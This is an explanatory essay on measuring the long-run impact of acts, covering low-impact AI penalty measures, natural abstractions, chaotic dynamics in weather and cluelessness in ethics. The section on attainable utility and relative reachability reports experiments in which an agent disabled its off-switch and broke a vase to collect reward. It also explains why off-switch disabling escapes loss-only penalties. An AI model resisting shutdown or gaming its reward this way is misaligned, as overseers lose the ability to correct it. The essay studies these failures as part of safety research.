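Here X means that the system turns on, u′ is any utility function from a large set, and S is any collection of facts that could be true whether or not the system turns on. A utility function gives each possible world a score. R is the largest difference that the system makes to the expected score, across all choices of u′ and S.

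Including facts in S prevents good and bad effects from cancelling out. Suppose a system would make the future better by 20 if Alice wins an election and worse by 20 if Bob wins, and each has a 50 per cent chance. The expected difference is 0, but if S includes the fact that Alice wins, the difference is 20.

Armstrong and Levinstein want the set to include nearly everything humans might care about, plus various other functions in case they have missed a loophole. They exclude functions that depend directly on whether the system is on. The choice of functions matters as much as the choice of features. If the set contained every possible way of scoring worlds from 0 to 1, one function would give 1 to every world the system makes more probable and 0 to all the others. R would then be at least the total variation distance for a complete description of the world, so it would be 1 for every system.

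### Goals that become easier or harder

Attainable utility, mentioned earlier as a way to measure power, takes a related approach. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, note that going hiking means you can't get to the airport as quickly. They suggest that an action which makes many unrelated goals easier or harder is probably a high-impact action. Their formula gives an action *a* in situation *s* a penalty of

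Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

Qᵢ is how well the agent could do at goal *i* if it took the action and then pursued that goal as effectively as possible. "Nothing" means the agent does nothing for one step before pursuing the goal. Suppose a factory robot could score 10 for keeping the floor clean, 8 for making widgets and 6 for delivering parcels. Spilling paint lowers the first score to 4, leaves the second at 8 and raises the third to 7, because the robot is now nearer the door. The sizes of the changes add up to 6 + 0 + 1 = 7 and the original scores add up to 24, so the penalty is 7/24, or about 0.29.

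The measure counts improvements as well as losses so that it penalizes a system for avoiding correction. If a system is about to be shut down permanently, disabling its off-switch makes it better able to achieve nearly every goal. A measure that counted only losses would give this action a penalty of 0.

Relative reachability, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) define in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, counts only losses. It uses states of the world instead of goals. The reachability of state *y* from state *x* is

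R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps it takes to get from *x* to *y*, and the maximum is over everything the agent could do. If γ is less than 1, states that take longer to reach count for less. If γ is 1, R is just the highest probability of ever reaching *y*. Relative reachability is then the average loss across all states:

d = (1/number of states) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

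Krakovna and colleagues prefer this to measuring only whether the agent could return to the baseline. The simpler measure gives any irreversible action the maximum penalty of 1, so an agent that had broken one vase would get no further penalty for breaking a hundred.

Suppose there are three vases, nobody can repair a broken one, and γ is 1. Each vase is either intact or broken, so there are eight possible states. An agent that leaves the vases alone could still reach all eight. If it breaks one vase, it can reach only four, so the relative reachability penalty is 0.5. Breaking the second vase raises the penalty to 0.75, and breaking the third raises it to 0.875. The penalty increases with the damage, but the first vase accounts for more than half of it. With a hundred vases, the first would still add 0.5 to the penalty, and the other ninety-nine together would add slightly less than that.

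The result also depends on how the analyst defines a state. If the only two states are an intact vase and a broken one, breaking the vase makes one of the two unreachable, for a score of 0.5. If the analyst counts nine places where the intact vase could stand as separate states, breaking it makes nine of ten states unreachable, for a score of 0.9. The analyst therefore has to choose a coarse-graining, which sets the differences between states to ignore, before calculating relative reachability.

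Turner and colleagues tested both measures in five small grid worlds, where the agent had to complete a task or let itself be switched off without causing a particular side effect. Attainable utility succeeded in all five and relative reachability in three. Under relative reachability, the agent disabled its off-switch in one world, and in another it rescued a vase from a conveyor belt for a reward and then put it back to break. They attribute these failures to the measure's baseline and to its counting only losses, and they expect that it would have succeeded in all five worlds with their choices on both.

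More surprisingly, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects, though none of them described the side effects to avoid. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports that a single random goal was enough to avoid many side effects in more complicated simulations. This suggests that the choice of goals may matter less than expected, at least when breaking something gets in the way of most goals. But relying on this for the long-run future would be a mistake, because an agent might change what people believe or enjoy without creating the kind of obstacle found in the simulations.

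Recent work departs somewhat from the original measures. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the goals with any scores that a group of overseers can supply, and adjusts the size of the penalty as mistakes occur. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of AI agents built on language models by testing for them, for example with a second model that imitates the agent's tools so that risky actions do no real damage.

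Analysts using measures like these must also decide whose abilities count. Attainable utility tracks what the AI system itself could achieve, and *Be Considerate* (2021) contrasts this with a proposal that rewards a system according to an estimate of a human's power to affect the future. To measure Napoleon's effect on history, an analyst might do better to ask which futures humanity could still reach than which goals Napoleon could still have achieved. That version of relative reachability would give extinction a very high score because extinction rules out nearly every future with people in it. However, the score would depend on how many such futures the analyst listed and how finely they were divided.

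### Information that survives at a distance

Some ways of dividing up the world seem more natural than others, but it is hard to explain why. Armstrong and Levinstein encountered this problem when they considered letting a system infer a general concept of low impact from cases in which another system was off. One concept that fits those cases is "nothing happens if the other system is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on". This concept is obviously artificial, but they found no easy way to rule out such concepts in general.

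Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, suggests that natural concepts summarise the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. The summary is usually much simpler than the thing itself. If he is right, many kinds of mind should learn roughly the same concepts, and these should be the ones humans care about.

He argues for part of this in *The Telephone Theorem*, which compares the world to the game in which people whisper a message down a line. Each person can lose information about the original message but can't recover what the previous person lost. Since the amount of information never rises and can't fall below zero, it must approach a limit. Near that limit, each step passes on almost all the remaining information. So any information that survives in the long run must be carried by something that stays almost exactly the same from one step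 to the next, such as the length of the message.

For a sealed box of gas, the position of each molecule soon becomes useless for prediction, but the total energy, number of molecules and volume remain useful. Information can also survive in many imperfect copies. Wentworth imagines cutting two pieces of string to match an original, then two more to match each of those, and so on. Every cut is slightly inaccurate, but the average length of all the latest pieces still carries information about the original. Laws, languages and religions might carry information about their founders in a similar way, since many people copy them at once.

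This seems promising for measuring long-run differences. An analyst could track only the features that in a thousand years will still carry information about the present. By the refinement result, any more detailed description that included those features would give a score at least as high.

But the theorem doesn't identify those features. One commenter on the post calls the mathematics "pretty tautological" and has no idea how to find conserved quantities in general. A feature might also become natural because powerful people use it. For example, a government could give citizens different rights based on the last digit of their birth year. The digit would then help predict people's lives far away and long afterwards, although it was an arbitrary choice.

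A more serious problem is that whether information survives doesn't determine whether it matters. A few numbers describing a planet's orbit help predict events millions of years later, so Wentworth's test would presumably include the same orbits that were a problem for the large-objects approach. A forgotten prisoner's suffering was bad even if it left no information behind. Someone who accepted all of Wentworth's features would also still have to decide how much each one counts.

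Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, study the related question of when two agents with different concepts can translate between those concepts. They give conditions that guarantee a translation when the agents make the same predictions about what they will observe but explain them using different hidden variables. This could help people who describe the same world in different terms, but not people who understand each other and disagree about what is valuable. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that this field has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

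### Is any choice neutral?

No useful coarse-graining can be neutral between all possible moral views. If two worlds differ at all, even only in the position of a pebble, one is better than the other on some possible moral view. A neutral description would therefore have to distinguish every pair of differing worlds. Only a complete description does that, and on a complete description every agent scores 1.

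Neutrality between the views that people actually hold is a more realistic aim. Suppose one person cares only about whether human wellbeing is high or low, and another cares only about whether tigers survive. They could combine their features into four classes. By the refinement result, the combined score will be at least as high as the score on either person's own feature. So if the combined score is close to 0, both can agree that the agent makes little difference.

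The combined score can also be misleadingly high. Suppose high wellbeing and tiger survival each have a 50 per cent chance, with or without the agent, so each person's own score is 0. The two outcomes are independent without the agent, but with the agent either both happen or neither does. The combined score is then 0.5, because two of the four classes rise from a probability of 0.25 to 0.5 and the other two fall to 0. The agent has changed only the correlation between the outcomes, which neither person cares about.

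Naiff and Goel suggest avoiding this problem by calculating a separate score for each person and using the highest. An action then has a high impact if any one person's score for it is high. In the tiger example, the result is 0. But the most sensitive person determines the result, so quarrying could count as a catastrophe if a single person considered it momentous to move any stone on a sacred mountain.

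A measure that depends on values in this way can still be useful, because choosing features requires less agreement than ranking outcomes. People can agree that "who governs Poland" belongs on the list even if they disagree about who should govern it. This gives some support to Naiff and Goel's conjecture that Gandhi and Hitler could have agreed about the impact of an invasion, although people who agree on the list may still disagree about how much weight each feature should get.

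Designers of low-impact systems can also tolerate overestimates of an action's impact. Naiff and Goel point out that these only make the system less useful, while underestimates could be dangerous. A historian comparing two rulers has less room for error in either direction, since overestimating one ruler's impact could reverse the ranking. Naiff and Goel add that a feature can be a good proxy even if nobody values it for its own sake. Few people care about the moon in itself, but its disappearance would affect many things they do care about.

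Naiff and Goel suggest training AI systems on people's ratings of how impactful various actions are, but those ratings depend on what people believe. Their example is that someone who loses their faith will stop thinking of private blasphemy as a high-impact act. In the year 1500, a list of features might have given prominence to the number of souls saved. Someone measuring impact over the next five hundred years has to choose features without knowing which of today's will seem equally out of place.

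## Chaotic dynamics: why small acts change events but not their probabilities

Two people who agree on the agent, the baseline and the features can still disagree about whether an act matters, because its realised difference may be enormous while its expected difference is close to zero. In a chaotic system, this is true of almost every small act. Two nearly identical starting points lead to very different futures, a property called sensitive dependence on initial conditions. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered it while working from a printout that had rounded .506127 to .506. According to Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years*, the forecast from the rounded numbers differed dramatically from the one with all six digits.

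Chaotic systems also mix, which means that a range of possible starting states spreads out until the probabilities of later events no longer depend on where the range began. Mixing therefore keeps the expected effect of a small act small, even though sensitive dependence makes its actual effect large.

### A simple chaotic system

A toy model of the weather starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). Any value above 0.75 counts as a storm. If x starts at 0.3, the next three values are 0.84, 0.5376 and about 0.994, so storms occur at the first and third steps.

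Suppose a sneeze moves the starting point by one ten-billionth. Each step multiplies the gap between the two sequences by about |4 − 8x|. This is close to 4 when x is near 0 or 1, and close to 0 when x is near 0.5, but averaged over many steps, the gap roughly doubles per step. After 33 doublings, one ten-billionth has become 0.86. The gap can't keep growing, because x stays between 0 and 1, and the two sequences soon become unrelated.

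A little trigonometry shows where the doubling comes from. Let x = sin²θ, where θ is an angle between 0° and 180°. Then

4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ)

so each step simply doubles the angle. If the result is more than 180°, we can subtract 180° without changing x. A storm is any angle between 60° and 120°, which is a third of the range.

Suppose a forecaster knows the starting angle only to within a millionth of the range, and considers every angle in that window equally likely. The window doubles in width at each step, so after 20 steps it covers the whole range and the probability of a storm is about 1/3. A window anywhere else would lead to the same forecast, and so would almost any other spread of starting points. One exception is a forecaster who knows that x is exactly 0.75, because x then stays there forever.

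If the sneeze shifts the angle by a ten-billionth of the range, it moves the forecaster's window by a ten-thousandth of the window's width. The total variation distance between the forecasts with and without the sneeze is therefore 0.0001 at the start. This distance can't rise, because the rule sends each angle to exactly one new angle, so it can merge possibilities but can't separate them. After about 33 steps, the largest possible difference in the probability of a storm begins to fall by roughly half at every step.

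But the sneeze may well change whether there is a storm. Once the two sequences have lost all correlation, each has a 1/3 chance of a storm on a given day. The chance that only the first has one is 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, and the same is true of the second. So they differ with probability 4/9, even though the difference between their storm probabilities tends to zero.

### Stripes in the dough

*Causation Beyond Manipulation* (Park 2023) illustrates mixing with the baker's map, which treats a square like a piece of dough. Each step rolls the square out to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle, and places the right half on top of the left. Suppose we want to know which starting points end up in the top half.

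After two steps, the starting points that end up in the top half form two vertical stripes, each a quarter of the square's width. Someone who could choose the starting point even roughly could guarantee the result. After 11 steps, there are 1,024 stripes, each 1/2,048 of the width. About half the points in any region much wider than a stripe end up in the top half, so someone who can only choose such a region has about a 50% chance of getting the result they want.

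The stripes also show why mixing depends on coarse-graining. The baker's map never merges two points, so two patches of dough that start apart never overlap, even after both have become thin stripes throughout the square. If positions are described exactly, the total variation distance between the patches is still 1 after a thousand steps. It approaches 0 only for features too coarse to distinguish the stripes, such as which half of the square a point is in. Similarly, an act could stop affecting the probability of a storm while still affecting the exact arrangement of the air.

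### The butterfly and the tornado

In *Predictability*, Lorenz (1972) asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. He pointed out that if one flap can, then so can all the butterfly's earlier and later flaps. In a revised version of the paper on the baker's map, Park (2025) argues that the tornado can depend counterfactually on the flap even though the flap doesn't change the tornado's probability.

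Park holds every other detail of the atmosphere fixed and considers all the slightly different ways the butterfly could flap or stay still. Each exact movement either leads to a tornado a month later or doesn't. Park compares the two sets of movements, flapping and staying still, to two cookies with sprinkles, where the sprinkles are the movements that lead to a tornado. The sprinkles are tiny and equally common in both cookies, so the probability of a tornado is almost exactly the same whether or not the butterfly flaps.

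The philosopher Barry Loewer writes that a butterfly's flap off Africa "can make a difference to the probability of a storm occurring in the Caribbean". Park thinks this is mistaken, and notes that Lorenz said a flap could just as well prevent a tornado as produce one. Park's objection is right for a storm far enough in the future, if we distinguish only between flapping and not flapping. But in a deterministic world, if we specify the exact flap and the exact state of everything else, the probability of the storm is either 0 or 1, as Park accepts. A very slight change to the flap could then change the probability from one to the other.

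Loewer and Park also disagree about what to hold fixed. Loewer suggests fixing only a rough description of the background. Park replies that this would make a tornado on a distant planet depend on the butterfly, even if no signal could travel between them in time. Given only a rough description of that planet's atmosphere, a tornado there is very improbable, so we would have to say it probably wouldn't have happened without the flap. This is a good reason to hold the exact background fixed when estimating a realised difference, even though nobody could measure that background exactly.

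Park distinguishes two ways the Texas tornado depends on the butterfly's flap. First, many small changes to the butterfly's movement would have prevented the tornado. Second, without the flap, the tornado very probably wouldn't have happened. If a tornado at that place and time has a probability of one in a million, removing the flap is like rolling the dice again, so the chance of getting the same tornado is only one in a million.

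The second kind of dependence is a strange basis for measuring importance, because whether it holds depends on how rare the later event is. Park gives the example of sunshine in the Mojave desert. If the chance of sunshine on a particular day is 99 per cent, it would probably have been sunny without the flap too. The butterfly therefore seems responsible for rare events but not common ones, although it has the same effect on the atmosphere in both cases.

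If John sneezes in London just before the tornado touches down in Texas, the sneeze doesn't change the tornado's probability because no variation in it could stop the tornado. The flap doesn't change the probability either, even though small differences in the flap can cause or prevent the tornado, because they switch the outcome back and forth so finely that their effects average out.

Whether the flap causes the tornado depends on the theory of causation. If causes have to make their effects more probable, it doesn't. On a slightly modified version of Lewis's original theory, it does, because the tornado probably wouldn't have happened without it. In a later theory, Lewis counts one event as a cause of another if changing the details of the first would substantially change the second. On that theory, almost everything in the atmosphere today is a cause of almost everything in it a few months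 from now.

Park concludes that the word "cause" has no determinate meaning here. People developed the concept to help them control things, and the causes they can use change what happens, and do so predictably. In ordinary life these two properties nearly always occur together, so nobody had to decide which of them the word requires. A long-range butterfly effect changes what happens, but not predictably. This seems a reasonable explanation for the disagreement, but it doesn't affect the measures, because both the realised difference and the expected difference can be clearly defined without the word "cause".

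### How long the weather stays predictable

Lorenz (1975) reported that small errors doubled about every four days in early simulations of the atmosphere, and generally every two to four days in larger models. The growth slows as the errors become large, and eventually the forecast is no better than a realistic state of the atmosphere picked at random.

If errors always grew at a constant rate, there would be no limit to how far ahead we could predict. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, give the standard formula for how long a prediction lasts:

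T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Here δ₀ is the initial error, Δ is the largest error we can tolerate, and λ is the growth rate. In the example with x, λ is ln 2 per step, so an error of one ten-billionth grows to 1 in about 33 steps. If weather errors doubled every three days, a forecaster could predict another 30 days ahead by making the initial error 1,000 times smaller, and could repeat this as often as measurement allowed.

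However, the formula applies only while the errors are very small, and air moves in swirls of many sizes. Errors grow much faster in small swirls than in large ones. In the standard theory of turbulence that Valadão and colleagues use, a swirl half as large takes about 63 per cent as long to turn over. Suppose an error takes one turnover to spread from swirls of one size to swirls twice as large, and the last of these stages takes five days. The stage before takes 3.1 days, the one before that takes 2.0, and so on. Even with infinitely many stages, the total is only about 13.5 days, so each further reduction in the initial error adds less time before the error reaches the largest swirls.

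Lorenz had proposed such a limit in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969). His model implied that one could predict motions the size of a cumulus cloud about an hour ahead, those the size of a weather system a few days ahead, and the largest ones a few weeks ahead. He suggested that some fluids that follow deterministic laws are "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems".

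*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) reviews estimates of how far ahead weather can be forecast. The commonly cited two-week limit comes from a 1966 report that found errors doubling every five days. A 2019 study estimated that a tenfold reduction in current errors in forecasts' starting conditions would make forecasts useful for about 15 days outside the tropics. Other simulations gave limits of 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them. Averaging many forecasts can extend some skill to about 23 days.

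Vonich and Hakim challenge these limits using GraphCast, an AI weather model. They searched for starting conditions that would have made GraphCast predict weather that had already happened in 2020. This reduced the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average, and in a smaller set of longer tests, the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. But the search used the later weather to choose the starting conditions, which no forecaster can do. When the researchers gave the same starting conditions to another AI model, the improvement peaked at only 21 per cent, on the fourth day. This suggests that the search had partly compensated for GraphCast's errors.

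AI weather models also may not reproduce the butterfly effect. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared them with simulations based on physical equations. In the physical simulations, the smallest disturbances grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. They grew much more slowly in the AI models, which had learned from data that left out small, fast motions. A version of the Pangu-Weather model that advances a day at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while a version that advances an hour at a time behaved more like a physical simulation but gave useful forecasts for only 2.0 days. So an AI model could forecast better than a physical one and still misrepresent what a small act changes.

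Durran and Weyn (2016) point out that in Lorenz's own model, an error in the largest motions degraded the forecast about as much as an equally large error in the smallest. They conclude that butterflies are irrelevant in practice. Their result gives forecasters a good reason to worry about larger errors first, but it doesn't show that the weather would have been the same without the butterfly. Even much smaller influences can change a chaotic system. Park cites a calculation in which two oxygen atoms collide repeatedly in a closed container. By the 56th collision, the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe has noticeably changed where they meet.

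These limits roughly indicate how long an ordinary act's effect on the weather can remain predictable. If someone lights a bonfire today, a forecaster might be able to predict its effect on the air nearby this afternoon. Three months from now, the bonfire may have changed which towns get rain, but its effect on each town's chance of rain will be close to zero.

### What climate ensembles separate

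Some acts do change the probabilities of weather far in the future. Climate scientists can detect this with an ensemble, a set of runs of the same model whose starting temperatures differ by a tiny fraction of a degree. The runs soon produce different weather, which shows how much variation comes from chaos alone. The scientists can then run a second ensemble under changed conditions, such as more carbon dioxide, and compare the two distributions of weather.

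For example, suppose a city has a heatwave in July 2080 in 10 of the 100 runs with less carbon dioxide and in 30 of the 100 runs with more. The extra gas has raised the probability of a heatwave by about 0.2, with some error because each ensemble has only 100 runs. In any one run, a tiny difference in the starting temperature could still determine whether a heatwave occurs that July. We would therefore learn very little about the effect of the gas from a single pair of runs, one from each ensemble.

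This method still works when conditions keep changing. Park explains that the atmosphere has no single long-run distribution, because the seasons and the composition of the air change. But if two ensembles start differently and then go through the same changes in conditions, they converge to the same distribution for each later date. Differences in the starting weather therefore gradually stop affecting the probabilities, unlike lasting differences in conditions.

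Changing the rule for x, instead of its starting value, can change how often storms happen. If the rule is 3.5x(1 − x), x normally settles into a cycle of four values: about 0.38, 0.83, 0.50 and 0.87. Two of these are storms, so for as long as this rule holds, storms happen half the time instead of a third of the time.

### The dilemma

Suppose we try to measure the importance of an act by its realised difference. The argument that this makes every act momentous has three premises:

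1. The world is chaotic enough that almost any act eventually changes which storms, accidents and meetings happen, and even who is born.
2. Some of these changes matter enormously.
3. An act is as important as the realised difference it makes.

It follows that almost every act, even a sneeze, is enormously important. Suppose each storm in the earlier example does 9 units of damage. On a given day in the distant future, the sneeze prevents a storm with probability 2/9, causes one with probability 2/9, and makes no difference with probability 5/9. The standard deviation of its effect that day is 6 units. Over 10,000 such days, far enough apart to be independent, the standard deviation of the total effect is 600 units. The longer the future lasts, the larger the sneeze's realised difference is likely to be.

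If we use the expected difference instead, we face the opposite problem:

1. The world mixes, so the probabilities of later events with an act and without it eventually become almost equal.
2. An act is important at a given date only if it makes an expected difference to what happens then.

Almost every act therefore eventually stops mattering in expectation. On each of the distant days in the example, the sneeze is as likely to cause a storm as to prevent one, so its expected effect is 0.

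If the stakes are large enough, a total variation of one in a billion can still allow an enormous expected difference, but mixing keeps shrinking the total variation. If it halves at every step, it becomes more than a billion billion times smaller after another 60 steps. The stakes would have to grow just as quickly for the expected difference to remain large.

The first argument implies that the realised difference is nearly useless for ranking people. If its premises are true, almost every particular event today would be different without Napoleon, and also without one of his obscure neighbours. A historian who wanted to show that Napoleon mattered more would have to compare what each changed over a shorter period, or what each made more likely.

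The second argument's conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because mixing removes the difference an act makes at late dates but not the value it has already added. Suppose a lifeguard saves a swimmer who then lives for another 50 years. Even if the rescue has no expected effect on the world a thousand years from now, those 50 years still count towards the total value of the future. The argument would weaken the case for the rescue only if that case depended on improving the world a thousand years from now.

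### The voter's breakfast again

The usual solution to the dilemma is to count only the differences that someone could predict. This is why Armstrong and Levinstein don't count the voter's breakfast of apricots as high impact, even though it changes the election result.

But we have to specify who is making the prediction, because the expected difference from the same breakfast depends on the predictor's information. For a cook who thinks the voter is equally likely to choose Alice after either breakfast, the expected difference is 0. A psychologist might know that apricots raise the chance of a vote for Alice by 2 percentage points. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that a single vote will decide the election, then for the psychologist the breakfast raises Alice's chance of winning by 0.00002. An AI system with exact information about how everyone else would vote, and how this voter would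 react to apricots, could calculate that the breakfast would decide the election, so for that system the expected difference would be 1.

This result seems right for someone designing an AI system. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if a system can't predict a chaotic outcome, its probability estimates with and without its action are likely to be closer together. This helps separate accidental effects from deliberate ones. A system that could choose a government by serving apricots would have great power, and its designers would want the penalty to reflect that. The approach works less well for comparing agents with different abilities, because an ignorant agent can score lower than a knowledgeable one for doing the same thing.

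An event's expected effect also depends on when the prediction is made. Before breakfast, the apricots have almost no expected effect on which laws the country will have next year. Once Alice has won, a forecaster might predict very different laws from those Bob would have passed. Her victory can therefore make a large expected difference even though the breakfast that led to it did not. The apricots would still deserve no special prominence in a history of her victory, because every other vote for her was just as necessary.

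If we count only predictable differences, we accept the second half of the dilemma, that most acts will eventually stop counting. We also assume that we shouldn't worry about effects nobody can foresee. That assumption is reasonable for next year's weather, where we have a good model of the probabilities. It is harder to defend where we don't know the probabilities, as with many acts that change who is born.

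### Systems that don't mix

Both halves of the dilemma rely on assumptions about how the world behaves. The second half fails for any system that hasn't mixed yet. Suppose an act moves the starting angle in the earlier example by a thousandth of the range, while the forecaster's window is still a millionth of the range wide. After 15 steps, the window covers only about 3 per cent of the range, so a storm might be certain with the act and impossible without it. By step 20, the probability of a storm is close to 1/3 with or without the act. A large act can therefore have a large expected effect for a while, even in a chaotic system.

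How long an act keeps affecting the probabilities of later events depends on the system. Park gives a characteristic timescale for chaos of about 5 seconds for a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) and about 14 days for the weather. He gives no figure for governments or religions. If the timescale for a form of government were 10,000 years, mixing would be no reason to ignore the effects of a new constitution over the next few centuries. Park says it is notoriously difficult to prove that even simplified physical systems are chaotic, so we can't assume that human history mixes because the weather does.

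Some systems never mix. Under the rule 3.5x(1 − x), a sequence that starts near 0.38 has storms at every odd-numbered step, and one that starts near 0.83 has them at every even-numbered step. Small errors in the starting point shrink, so a forecaster could say whether there will be a storm at step 1,000,000. An act that moves the starting point from 0.38 to 0.83 reverses the forecast, and its expected difference never fades.

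The first half of the dilemma can also fail, because some disturbances die out. In the baker's map, horizontal gaps double at each step but vertical gaps halve. If an act moves a point slightly up or down but not sideways, the trajectories with and without the act usually get closer together, and the act soon makes almost no realised difference.

A system can also mix in some respects but not in others. Suppose the sealed box of gas mentioned earlier has perfectly insulated walls, and someone warms the gas for a second and then reseals the box. Nobody could predict how this will change the path of any particular molecule, but the gas will stay warmer for as long as the box remains sealed. The warming therefore makes a permanent expected difference to the temperature but almost no expected difference to any one molecule's position.

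## When the probabilities themselves are unknown

In the toy model of the weather, we could calculate expected differences because we knew how likely storms were. We can't do the same for most questions about the far future. Someone who asks whether a new law makes humanity more likely to flourish in a thousand years may have no good reason to choose one probability over another. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness.

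### Acts that change who is born

*Cluelessness* (Greaves 2016) traces the possible effects of stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road. Both people make the rest of their journeys at slightly different times than they otherwise would, which delays other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and the delay will almost certainly change which sperm fertilises the egg. The resulting child will act differently from the one who would have been born, and so affect the timing of other conceptions. The number of people who owe their existence to the act therefore grows with each generation.

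Lenman (2000), in *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, uses such effects to argue against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman* (2009) breaks his argument into steps, which amount to the following:

1. Acts that change who is born usually have enormous effects that nobody can trace.
2. Many of the most morally important acts, such as killings, obviously change who is born, and a very large number of trivial acts do so indirectly.
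3. The foreseeable effects of these acts are therefore a tiny part of their actual effects.
4. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
5. If consequentialism is true, we can therefore hardly ever know whether we are acting rightly.
6. But we sometimes do know. Hitler was wrong to start the Holocaust, even though it changed who was born on a huge scale.
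7. Consequentialism is therefore false.

A measure of long-run differences doesn't depend on the last four steps, because it doesn't classify acts as right or wrong. But the first three steps are a problem for it, because if they are true, the foreseeable part of a realised difference is almost no guide to the whole.

The measure would still fail even if history depended less on who is born. The MIT notes suggest that the Holocaust might have happened even if Hitler had never existed, and other large events may be overdetermined in the same way. But as Greaves points out, everything one child does in a lifetime is very unlikely to differ in value from everything another child would have done by less than the value of helping one old lady once.

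Another reply is to stop counting consequences once someone else makes a free choice. The helper's act would then have few distant consequences, because other people's decisions come in between. This might work for assigning blame, but a counterfactual measure can't use it, since those decisions would have been different in the baseline.

### Why distant effects neither fade nor cancel

Greaves rejects the philosopher J. J. C. Smart's view that we can usually ignore remote consequences because they shrink towards zero "like the furthermost ripples on a pond". She argues that a child born in the tenth generation after an act can do as much good or harm as one born in the first.

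The good and bad effects partly cancel out, but the size of their total tends to grow with the number of effects, as it did for the sneeze and the storms. Suppose helping the old lady is worth 1 unit, and the act also has 10,000 independent later effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. The later effects have less than a 1 per cent chance of adding up to exactly zero, and their total is on average about 80 units away from zero. The act has a 49.6 per cent chance of making the world worse overall.

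Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50 per cent confident that one act will have better actual consequences than another. We therefore have almost no idea whether any act's realised difference is positive or negative.

### The reply from indifference

The expected difference seems to avoid this problem. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but for every story in which it does, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past her does. If we give the two stories in each pair equal probabilities, the unforeseeable effects add exactly zero to the expected difference. In the example with 10,000 later effects, the expected difference is then the 1 unit we could foresee.

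Lenman objects that this reply relies on the principle of indifference, by which we give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle can produce contradictory probabilities, depending on how we divide the possibilities. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and all we know is that its cover is a single colour. The probability that it is red is 1/2 if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but 1/10 if they are ten different colours, including red.

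Greaves accepts that the principle is false when applied to every way of dividing up the possibilities. But she thinks some restricted version must be true, because we rely on it all the time. If we know nothing about a coin except that it has two sides, we should give heads a probability of 1/2. Researchers interpreting medical trials also often start by treating the possibilities as equally likely. She doesn't know how to state the restricted version in general, but thinks it clearly applies to the case of the old lady.

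This is convincing because the stories about the old lady come in matching pairs, so it is clear how to divide them up. For effects that pass through the weather, mixing also gives a physical reason to expect equal probabilities.

Lenman's second objection is that the only reason to consider expected consequences is that doing so leads to better actual consequences, and we can't know whether it does. The MIT notes reply that there may be independent reasons to judge an act by its expected consequences. They add that a human life doesn't become less valuable because other lives are also at stake, so our ignorance of distant effects doesn't weaken the reason to save someone in front of us.

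In *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, Dorsey (2012) compares Lenman's argument with scepticism about whether we can know anything about the world. He thinks cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism troubles people who believe in a world independent of our minds. This reply might save consequentialism as a theory, but it doesn't provide the probabilities needed to calculate an expected difference.

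### Specific reasons on both sides

Greaves calls the old lady's case simple cluelessness and thinks the reply from indifference solves it. She contrasts it with complex cluelessness, which arises when we have some reasons to think one act's unforeseeable effects will tend to be better, other reasons to think they will tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

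Her main example is a charity that gives away bednets to prevent malaria. The standard estimate of its value counts only the deaths it prevents among children under five. But each child who survives adds one person to the population for perhaps 60 years, and may have children too. Parents may also have fewer children when fewer children die. If the population grows, there are arguments that this is good and others that it is bad. Governments might also provide less healthcare if foreigners pay for it, and citizens might stop demanding it.

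Any of these effects could matter more than the lives saved directly. They also don't come in symmetrical pairs, because the arguments that the world has too many people don't mirror the arguments that it has too few. We could still give each side a probability of 1/2, but no plausible principle requires that whenever arguments are inconclusive.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a more serious problem than Greaves believes. The boundary is certainly unclear. If helping the old lady makes her a little less likely to be hit by a car, it has some of the same effects on population as a bednet does.

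Greaves herself doubts whether complex cluelessness is as troubling as it seems. People also face it when they choose a degree, decide whether to have children or consider giving up caffeine, and most of them decide without despair. She suggests that donors who can't decide may be worrying too much, or that their discomfort has another source.

### A size without a sign

Imprecise probabilities are one way to represent complex cluelessness. A forecaster has a set of probability functions, each compatible with the evidence, instead of one probability for each outcome. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) defends this approach on the grounds that choosing one function from the set would often be arbitrary.

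Suppose the future will be worth either 100 or 60, as in the earlier example, and an act changes the probability of the better future by anything between −0.02 and +0.03.

| Change in probability | Expected difference | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | −0.8 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.03 | +1.2 | 0.03 |

The expected difference lies between −0.8 and +1.2, so we know roughly how large it could be but not whether it is positive or negative. The total variation lies between 0 and 0.03. That range could be enough information for the designer of a low-impact system, but not for a philanthropist deciding whether to fund the act.

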